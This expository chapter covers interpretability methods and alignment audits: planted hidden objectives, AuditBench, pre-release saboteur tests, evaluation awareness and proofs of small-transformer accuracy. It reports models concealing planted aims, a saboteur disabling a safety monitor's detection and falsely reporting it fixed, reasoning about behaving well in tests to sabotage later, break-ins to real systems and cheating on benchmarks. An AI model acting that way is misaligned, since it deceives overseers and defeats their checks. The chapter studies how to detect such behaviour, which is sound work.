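One researcher removes r and s, finds that p + q still gives the right answer for all four possible inputs, and concludes that the network looks for a without b and for b without a. Another removes p and q, finds that r − 2s also gives the right answer every time, and concludes that the network counts the inputs and cancels the count when it reaches 2. Each account describes a part of the network that is sufficient to produce every answer, and the two parts share no neurons. Testing which neurons are necessary doesn't help to choose between the accounts, because the network still answers correctly when either pair is removed.

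In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found such conflicts in trained networks. They trained very small networks on logical functions like this one, so they could list and test every candidate explanation. Different parts of the same network reproduced its behaviour, a single part often had several valid interpretations, and more than one algorithm passed tests based on interventions. The usual criteria therefore did not pick out a unique explanation, even though the researchers could test every candidate.

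Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Both accounts of the invented network correctly predict all its answers. But if later training damaged r and s, someone who believed the counting account would expect the network to fail, when in fact its answers would stay the same.

Claude's addition can also be described in more than one way. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who described addition in language models as something like reading several clocks. Each clock tracks a number's remainder after division by a different amount, such as 10 or 100, and the model combines the readings. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of this method, so the two accounts may be compatible. But they acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation. The choice of substitute model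 also affects the graph. The average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with a layer-by-layer substitute and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. In one case, the layer-by-layer graph contained a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer. If the real model uses the chain, the shorter, more readable graph is inaccurate.

### Readable features from random parameters

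A more basic worry is that a method might find plausible explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis reported activity related to the task, because it tested a very large number of places in the brain without correcting for chance matches. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on learned models has the same problem. They point to several kinds of method, including some based on interventions, that have produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters.

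One of their examples is a 2025 study by Heap and co-authors, who applied sparse autoencoders to language models with randomised parameters. Such models can't do anything useful with text, yet the autoencoders produced features that scored about as highly on an automated test of readability as features from trained models.

A random network still receives real text, so its representations of "Canada" and "cheese" differ simply because the inputs differ. In such a network, a feature that is active only on the word "Canada" is easy to label, but it reflects a pattern in the text rather than something the model learned. Being able to label a feature is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it.

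The result undermines the addition graph less. A network with random parameters cannot add 36 and 59, so it has no correct 95 that an intervention on its "ends in 6" feature could turn into a 98. The objection is strongest when researchers present a list of readable features as their finding, and weaker when they predict how a change to the model will affect its output and then test the prediction.

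### Better tests

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reported with its uncertainty and compared with specific alternatives. At a minimum, this means running the same analysis on a random network and counting only findings that go beyond what it produces there. For addition, the obvious alternative is the school method, and the two accounts imply different mistakes. Forgetting to carry makes an answer ten too low, while a model that gets the last digit right but misjudges the size could just as well be ten too high. Counting both kinds of error over thousands of new sums would test the account without requiring agreement on what the features mean.

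Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, wants to make prediction the general standard. Steinhardt works at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems, and proposes turning each question about a model into a short program that anyone can run. One example concerns *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The program generates 20 tasks, gives them to the model with and without a label identifying them as a safety evaluation, and has another model rate the skill of each answer from 0 to 10. If the labelled answers score more than 1.5 points lower on average, the program reports sandbagging. Such programs can also change a model's representations and record the effect.

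Transluce plans to train an assistant to predict the results of many such programs. Running a program would show whether the prediction was right, which provides the ground truth that explanations of large models usually lack. But that ground truth applies only to the question as defined in the program. Whoever writes the program decides that a gap of 1.5 points is enough and that the rating model rates skill fairly, and a large gap could have a cause other than a deliberate effort to do badly.

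A more modest standard is whether the explanation helps someone do a job. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had adopted this standard over the past year. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards directly solving problems that matter for safety, and would measure its progress by experiment. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same change, Neel Nanda discusses a project on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He says that pursuing near-complete understanding contributed practically nothing to the project. Subtracting the model's representations on one prompt from those on another did work, and the same method produces the steering vectors in the research on owls and cats.

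Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on understanding a model's mechanisms fully by breaking them into readable parts, as in the addition graph. Over the past year it has prioritized work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, and the need for partial ones has become more urgent. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it. Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra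 is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Usefulness is easier to measure than faithfulness but can't always substitute for it. A monitor that catches every known case of bad behaviour may be responding to something that merely accompanied the behaviour in those cases. It would then fail when the circumstances changed, and people couldn't predict the failure from its record. To know whether it will work in a new situation, they need some evidence about what it detects.

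### Translating internal activity into text

Anthropic now relies most on tools that translate a model's representations into words. One such tool, the *Jacobian lens*, produces single words. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in a later layer changes when a number in an earlier layer changes slightly. Researchers average these tables over many positions in many texts to get a fixed formula that converts a representation in the middle of the model into the concepts it tends to make the model express. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that is better at finding the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. Some positions give very noisy tables that spoil the average, so this version groups similar representations, computes a separate table for each group, and mostly ignores the groups that give poor results.

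A *natural language autoencoder* describes a model's internal representations in whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the model they were studying. The first copy receives a representation, which is a list of numbers, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it. The second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals and teaches the second to make them closer.

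The score for this is the *fraction of variance explained*:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt representation) / (average squared distance of representations from their mean)

If representations have an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and the rebuilt versions have an average squared error of 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Guessing the mean every time would score 0, and perfect copies would score 1. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

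A good score shows that the text carries information about the representation, but not that the text is true. The two copies could develop a private code in which "cheese" meant Canada, and the score would be just as high. At the start of the project, untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of texts, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalised the first copy for drifting too far from normal language. This keeps the descriptions readable, but the experiments with random networks showed that readability is weak evidence.

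Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions in other ways. The easiest is to compare them with the text that the model was reading. Many descriptions contain false details. When a text mentioned a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text did not mention. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and distrust specifics. This check works only for claims about the text, so it can't confirm a claim about what the model is planning.

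The researchers tested whether a description reflected Claude's plan by editing the description. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description of Claude's internal representation already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude had chosen its rhyme in advance. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to Claude's representation. Claude stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. But it is hard to explain why the edit would change the rhyme if the description were unrelated to the plan.

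Descriptions can also point to a cause that people can confirm elsewhere, in which case they only have to be good enough to show where to look. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and the descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then searched the training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

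The hardest claims to check are those about what a model believes, such as whether it suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they have no ground truth for such beliefs, so they checked whether the tool's descriptions vary as expected. The descriptions mentioned a test more often when the model was working on an actual evaluation than when it was talking to real users, and less often after the researchers had rewritten an evaluation to make it more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the tool detects something related to suspicion, but much the same pattern would appear if the tool responded to artificial-sounding text whether or not the model had concluded anything from it.

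Anthropic already bases monitors of its models in everyday use on such tools, but Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Researchers can measure the tools' reliability by trying them on a model in which they have planted a hidden aim.

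## Finding a planted objective: audits where the right answer is known

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden aim in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the addition example, and asked auditors who didn't know the aim to find it. Because the researchers had chosen the aim, they knew the right answer and could judge the auditors' methods against it.

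### A model that exploits its grader

In post-training, developers often train a language model to write answers that a *reward model* scores highly. The reward model is a second model, trained on people's choices between answers to predict which answers people prefer. But reward models make mistakes. If one wrongly gave recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, the language model could raise its score by adding chocolate to a soup. Marks and colleagues planted a general form of this fault in a language model, giving it the objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, even if users would not want it.

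They trained the model in three stages:

1. The model learned from invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models as if researchers had discovered them.
2. The researchers trained it to act on most of these biases, but withheld five.
3. They trained it not to reveal its aim. One of the invented biases fitted this stage, because the documents claimed that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour.

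The five withheld biases made it possible to check whether the model had learned only the specific behaviours it was trained to show. It also acted on biases it had only seen described, so it had apparently learned something more general.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five practised in training and five withheld from it, and found that training increased both kinds of behaviour. The behaviour carried over to the withheld biases when the model learned from pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, but not when it only imitated high-scoring ones.

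The right answer in such a game is therefore partly an inference, because the researchers know what they trained the model on but infer what it learned from its behaviour on a few withheld cases. A model that only did what those documents described, with no general tendency to seek high scores, would pass the same check. An auditor who described either aim would deserve credit, but the two models could behave differently in situations the documents don't cover.

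### What the four teams could see

In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With *black-box* access an auditor can only supply inputs and observe outputs. *White-box* access adds the parameters, the source code and the training procedure. *Outside-the-box* access covers the system's wider context, including its training data.

Marks and colleagues gave four teams three days to look for worrying behaviour in the model and work out its cause. The three teams that had the parameters and the training data all found the planted objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

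A person who only talks to such a model can still notice odd behaviour. The replica wrote that July has 31.0 days, and it recommended documentaries after explaining photosynthesis. But the fourth team could not establish that one aim lay behind the model's behaviour. Asking the model doesn't help much. Before the concealment training, the replica answered that reward models favour such habits. Afterwards, it described its way of writing odds as "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful".

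The result doesn't prove that black-box auditing must fail, since only one team had to rely on it. Every other team had both the parameters and the training data, so the game can't separate the value of one from that of the other. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second game in which auditors had to identify sandbagging models and black-box access was not enough.

The successful teams used three kinds of method, and each worked for reasons that may not hold elsewhere.

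**Searching the training data.** Because the invented documents describe the biases in plain language, a team that saw chocolate in too many recipes could search for the word and find a document that explained it. A word search would find nothing in the owl numbers. For most commercial models, outsiders have no training data to search.

**Reading internal features.** Sparse autoencoders, which recover readable features from a model's representations, can show what odd habits have in common. In the replica, a single feature was active on the invented documents and also when the model gave a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. But in the original Llama model the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor would have learned little from its usual label. The researchers already knew what they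 had planted when they found the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know. Marks and colleagues' auditors had an easier task in one respect, because their autoencoder had also been trained on the invented documents.

**Testing behaviour in unusual ways.** A model that conceals its aim when it answers as an assistant may reveal it when it writes something else. When Marks and colleagues had their model write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed information about reward-model biases. When it continued a third-person description of "the assistant", 11.4% did. An auditor who takes 20 samples has a 91% chance of at least one revealing answer at the higher rate and a 21% chance at the lower rate. In the replica, both rates were close to zero after concealment training. The method's success depended on training details that an auditor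 of an unfamiliar model would not know.

### AuditBench

A team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer, and auditing one model reveals little about others. *AuditBench* addresses both problems by using 56 models and an AI agent as the auditor. Bricken, Wang and colleagues had already shown in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) that agents could do some auditing. One of their agents held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

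The 56 models combine 14 behaviours with two ways of planting each one and two ways of training the model not to confess it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many answers, while others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training it either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They also used two kinds of training to make the model conceal the behaviour. The weaker kind showed it good examples of not confessing, and the stronger kind also penalised confessions.

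The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
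|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three unusual ways of sampling the model's text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A steering vector meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

A tool could give good evidence and still not help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. One cause was that the agent sometimes didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, where the model continues a text outside any conversation, the agent never used it. The helper model removed this cause by doing the work automatically.

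Other tools distracted the agent. When it had Petri's summaries to read, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of the audits where it read them, it used questions to pursue ideas taken from them. The honesty vector was worse, because it often made models admit to faults they did not have. A confession can therefore be as misleading as a denial, and the researchers could tell which confessions were false only because they knew what had been planted.

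Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but did not work out what it meant, because thinking of a hypothesis is harder than checking one. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. The autoencoder's features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

White-box tools helped in some cases. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with an autoencoder. Two of the helper-model tools, which need no access to the model's internals, each succeeded in 15.

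The overall percentages also average over large differences between kinds of model. The best tool, text completion with a helper, succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, unsurprisingly, since those models had learned to continue documents about their own behaviour. Models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training were much harder to audit. Across all the tools, audits of them succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools raised the success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger concealment training. A developer who had tested a tool only on the easy models would have trusted it too much.

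### From planted aims to real ones

The faults that developers worry about most arise by accident in a long training process, and they may leave different traces than planted ones do. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit for this reason, because brief training on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses this property in a white-box method that compares a model's parameters before and after the extra training and keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference, which isolates the planted behaviour. An aim that formed gradually during the main training might not produce such a concentrated change, and there might be no clean earlier version to compare.

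They reply that nobody knows which kind of planted model best resembles a future one, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds and remaining uncertain. The replication argues that its planted behaviour is realistic because exploiting a reward model's errors is a known fault of leading models and contributes to their tendency to flatter users. These planted models may even be harder to audit in one respect, because researchers trained them to deny their behaviour, whereas a model with an accidental fault may show it openly.

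Audits that find nothing pose a more serious problem. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour like those in *AuditBench*, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it catches 58% of the faulty models, it passes the other 42 along with the 900 sound ones, so 4.5% of the models that pass are faulty. If it catches 22%, it passes 78 faulty models and the figure is 8.0%, little better than the 10% before the audit. These figures cover only behaviours like the planted ones. Each model in *AuditBench* also has just one planted behaviour, so an agent that finds it has finished the task, but the auditor of a real model cannot know whether there are more behaviours to find.

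The assumption about false alarms is generous too. All 56 models contain a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report one in a sound model. The agent was instructed to identify a planted behaviour, and it would make ten guesses about a sound model as well.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model. Starting from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work, they trained three models to sabotage the company and two sound models with no such aim. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that it was fixed.

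Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models. He classified all of them correctly and was more than 97% confident about each saboteur. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is real evidence, though from a small sample. Bowman still gave each sound model some chance, below 50%, of being a saboteur, partly because one of them had given a false report when acting as a monitor.

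On its own, Petri exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and its notes on individual conversations almost always described the behaviour correctly. But the overall summary and average scores hid these incidents, because all five models often behaved erratically in other ways. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

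Treutlein and colleagues present this as a basic test that an audit has to pass before anyone relies on it for harder cases. They did not train the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and the models also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. Bowman also missed some evidence. One saboteur, asked to continue a sentence about its next deployment, wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. The researchers had removed the sabotage instructions, and the reasoning about them, from its training examples, so they suggest this may be a case of the subliminal learning seen in the owl experiment.

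### What a pre-release assessment inspects

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, and Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. The accompanying *system card*, a developer's report on its tests of a model, includes an alignment assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through it part by part, and the evidence falls into several kinds:

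- The behaviour that Anthropic observed in training and in a pilot period of use, including how the model gained high scores without doing the task and what it did with impossible tasks.
- An automated audit of behaviour, along with tests of honesty, of bias in the model's own favour, and of attempts to leave a restricted computing environment.
- Tests by the UK AI Security Institute.
- Readings of the model's internal representations.
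- Tests of whether the model could evade oversight, for example by controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment remains "low" in the card, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. The rating is a judgement based on all this evidence, not calculated from the tests by a formula. Treutlein and colleagues had known answers for their five models, but nobody has one against which to score this rating.

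That rating depends heavily on which situations people have tested, as its recent history shows. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still called the alignment risk of Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5, "very low". Then the UK AI Security Institute reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards included in the general-release models. After this and similar incidents,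 Anthropic raised its estimate of the alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

The June assessment may have measured what it was designed to measure, but an average over one set of test conversations does not give the rate of misbehaviour in a different setting. Treutlein and colleagues warn that the absolute scores from such an audit mean little because they depend on an arbitrary mix of prompts.

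Auditors can miss an event even when they know what kind they are looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company found three of them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search began with 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

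Outsiders have seen less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assesses the company's argument about misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, so they could judge its reasoning but not check its evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had access to the model itself and some information from the company, but its contribution to the system card concerns the model's ability to do AI research. An outside organisation named in a system card may therefore have had access to the model without a mandate to examine its alignment.

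### When a model recognises the test

A behavioural test is useful only if the model would act the same way outside it, and a model that recognises tests may not. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking a web research benchmark and decrypted the stored answers. Answers obtained this way are evidence of a skill, but not of the web research skill that the benchmark measures.

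The effect can be harder to see for alignment. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' test conversations, an employee ordered a saboteur to release an AI model without authorisation. The saboteur wrote out its reasoning about whether the situation was real or a test, and noted that refusing in a test might earn it more freedom to commit sabotage later. It then found that the employee's claimed authority did not exist and refused, so an auditor who looked only at the action would have recorded good behaviour.

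If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an audit will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of an auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. A model that misbehaves 6% of the time everywhere would give the same result, although it misbehaves less often in real use. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs to know how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes.

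Anthropic's system card for the 5.2 models gives a figure for the first. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the conversations from the automated audit, and a judging model scored each for signs that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of conversations with Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures rely on readings of what the model believes, and there is still no ground truth to check those readings against. cheema mainly objects that the card barely estimates the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour. The objection is strong, because a reader can't tell from the 43% alone whether to adjust the audit's results a little or a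 lot.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 in both conditions, but testing it only with the added line would have underestimated its rate of cheating almost fivefold. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one artificial task, chosen because it seemed likely to be revealing, and the added line may have worked partly as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome.

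Believing that a situation is a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In the four break-ins, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic concluded that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An auditor therefore can't assume that models behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests and add a margin to correct for the difference.

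Planted models could help to measure the distortion. The saboteurs in the 2026 game were not trained to recognise tests, and Treutlein and colleagues propose building saboteurs that do recognise them. Because the researchers would know how such a model behaves in ordinary work, they could measure how much of its sabotage an audit fails to elicit.

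## Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

A mathematical proof about a model's trained parameters can cover every possible input, while an audit covers only the situations that somebody thought to test. The proof can therefore hold even if the model behaves differently during testing. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied this criterion, the strictest available, to transformers that do one simple task. It proved statements of the form "this model gives the right answer on at least 95% of inputs".

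### The largest of four numbers

Each model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. The specification is complete because it fixes the right answer for every input. The team trained 151 models, which differ only in their random starting points and training examples. Each has a single attention mechanism and no neurons, and was trained on 384,000 random inputs.

With four positions and 64 possible numbers at each, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. Running a model on all of them and counting the correct answers proves its accuracy, because no input is left untested. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. This *brute-force* proof requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

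Every extra position multiplies the number of inputs by 64. For 20 positions, the brute-force proof would take about a billion trillion times as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, far more than the observable universe's 10⁸⁰ or so atoms.

### Replacing inputs with cases

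A proof can be much shorter if it uses the structure of the program. In the lender's program, checking the sign of w1 was enough to settle the question about higher incomes for every possible applicant.

Gross and colleagues first worked out the transformer's mechanism, using methods like those in the study of Claude's addition. The model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, so the largest number in the input gets most of the attention. It then copies whatever it attends to.

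This structure lets a few simple inputs stand in for many complicated ones. Take the input 12, 50, 30, 20 and compare the right answer, 50, with one wrong answer, 49. Each number in the input adds to the lead of 50 over 49 or subtracts from it, by an amount that depends only on that number and on the last number in the input. (This leaves aside small effects of position, for which the proof assumes the worst order. The model also divides the total by the overall amount of attention, which can shrink a lead but never reverse it.) Suppose that the 50 contributes 10, the final 20 contributes −1, a 12 contributes −2 and a 30 contributes −4:

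| Input | Lead of 50 over 49 |
|---|---|
| 12, 50, 12, 20 | 10 − 1 − 2 − 2 = 5 |
| 30, 50, 30, 20 | 10 − 1 − 4 − 4 = 1 |
| 12, 50, 30, 20 | 10 − 1 − 2 − 4 = 3 |

The lead for the mixed input is the average of the other two leads, so it is positive if both of those are. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are 87,360 ways to choose a largest number, a last number no larger than that and a third number smaller than the largest, and each needs only a few checks.

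The shortcut can undercount the inputs that the model gets right. If a 30 contributed −5, the lead for 30, 50, 30, 20 would be −1 and the model would get that input wrong. It would still get the mixed input right, with a lead of 2, but the shortcut could no longer prove this, so the mixed input would have to be counted as an error. The result is therefore a *lower bound*, a figure that the true accuracy cannot fall below.

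Each of these proofs has two parts. People write a general argument once, showing that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this design. A computer then performs the calculation on one model's parameters. The calculation accounts for nearly all of a proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations.

The three-number proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. The computation it needs also grows slowly with the number of positions. On models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, it guaranteed 88.4% in under two minutes.

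### What shorter proofs give up

Gross and colleagues also tried 100 strategies that avoid checking every three-number case. These strategies assume that every number well below the largest does as much harm as the worst of them. Some also simplify the model's attention. For each possible last number, a row of 64 scores determines how much attention the model pays to each number. These 64 rows are nearly identical, so one row can replace them all if the proof accounts for the error.

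| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the three-number cases | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid the three-number cases | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| A cheaper treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The averaging step shows how knowledge of a model can improve a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose one part of a model adds 10 to the lead when the largest number is even and 0 when it is odd, while another part does the opposite. The lead is always 10. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives a bound of 0, because it assumes the largest number is odd for the first part and even for the second. If the researchers know that the second part depends mainly on the largest number, they can add the second part's average for each largest number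 to the first part before taking the worst case, which gives a bound of 10.

An ordinary test would estimate accuracy better than any of the short proofs. Running a model on 10,000 random inputs would normally give an estimate within a tenth of a percentage point of its true accuracy. But the proof's figure is certain, and because the proof handles groups of inputs separately, Gross and colleagues can also calculate a bound for unevenly distributed inputs. If someone deliberately chose inputs from the 5% that the three-number proof does not cover, though, the model's accuracy on them would not be guaranteed.

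The general arguments also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the arguments do not strictly apply to the model as a computer runs it. Gross and colleagues think existing methods could bound the effect of rounding, but they left this for later work. The loss of the Ariane 5 rocket shows that number formats can matter.

### Errors that add up only on paper

Replacing the rows of attention scores with a single row causes only a small error. But the model produces those scores by multiplying several smaller tables of parameters, and a shorter proof would simplify each table without multiplying them out. When Gross and colleagues tried this, each simplification introduced a small error, and because they didn't know how the errors would combine, they had to assume the worst case. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error,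 which made the guarantee worthless.

Suppose 100 parts of a model each contribute an error of 0.1, upwards or downwards. The total is typically about 1 if the directions are unrelated, because the errors mostly cancel, but it is 10 if they all point the same way. A correct answer that leads by 5 is safe in practice, but a proof can't guarantee it without a reason why enough of the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. This would be a serious problem for large models, where the errors of each layer pass into the next.

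### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Researchers have trouble showing that their explanations of a model's mechanism are faithful. Gross and colleagues suggest that proofs could measure faithfulness, because a correct explanation should allow a short proof that still gives a good bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to grade mechanistic explanations produced by any method, and cites later papers by Wu and co-authors (2024) and Jaburi and co-authors (2025) on the same approach. Unlike a readability rating, the grade does not depend on whether an explanation sounds sensible. A feature that is easy to label but that the model never uses would not help shorten a proof.

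The experiments give some support to the idea. Gross and colleagues counted the numbers that each proof strategy leaves unexplained and therefore has to look up. Brute force treats the model as an unexplained table with 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The three-number proof leaves about 16,000 unexplained, and the shortest proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Among proofs that simplified attention in the same way, the bound was also better for models that the simplification described more accurately. In the clearest case, this accuracy accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

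Proof length alone is not a useful measure, because a proof that accuracy is at least 0% requires no calculation. Considering length and bound together still gives awkward results. Across all the strategies, those that used more understanding gave worse bounds, although more faithful explanations gave better bounds within each type of proof. Gross and colleagues reply that an explanation is a form of compression, which usually loses information.

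Length also depends on what a proof may take for granted. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the same theorem that Claude wrote in 13 million lines. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing the number of operations in proofs of the same kind. But the shortest known proof may still be far longer than the shortest possible one, so a long proof might reflect a lack of ingenuity rather than a poor explanation.

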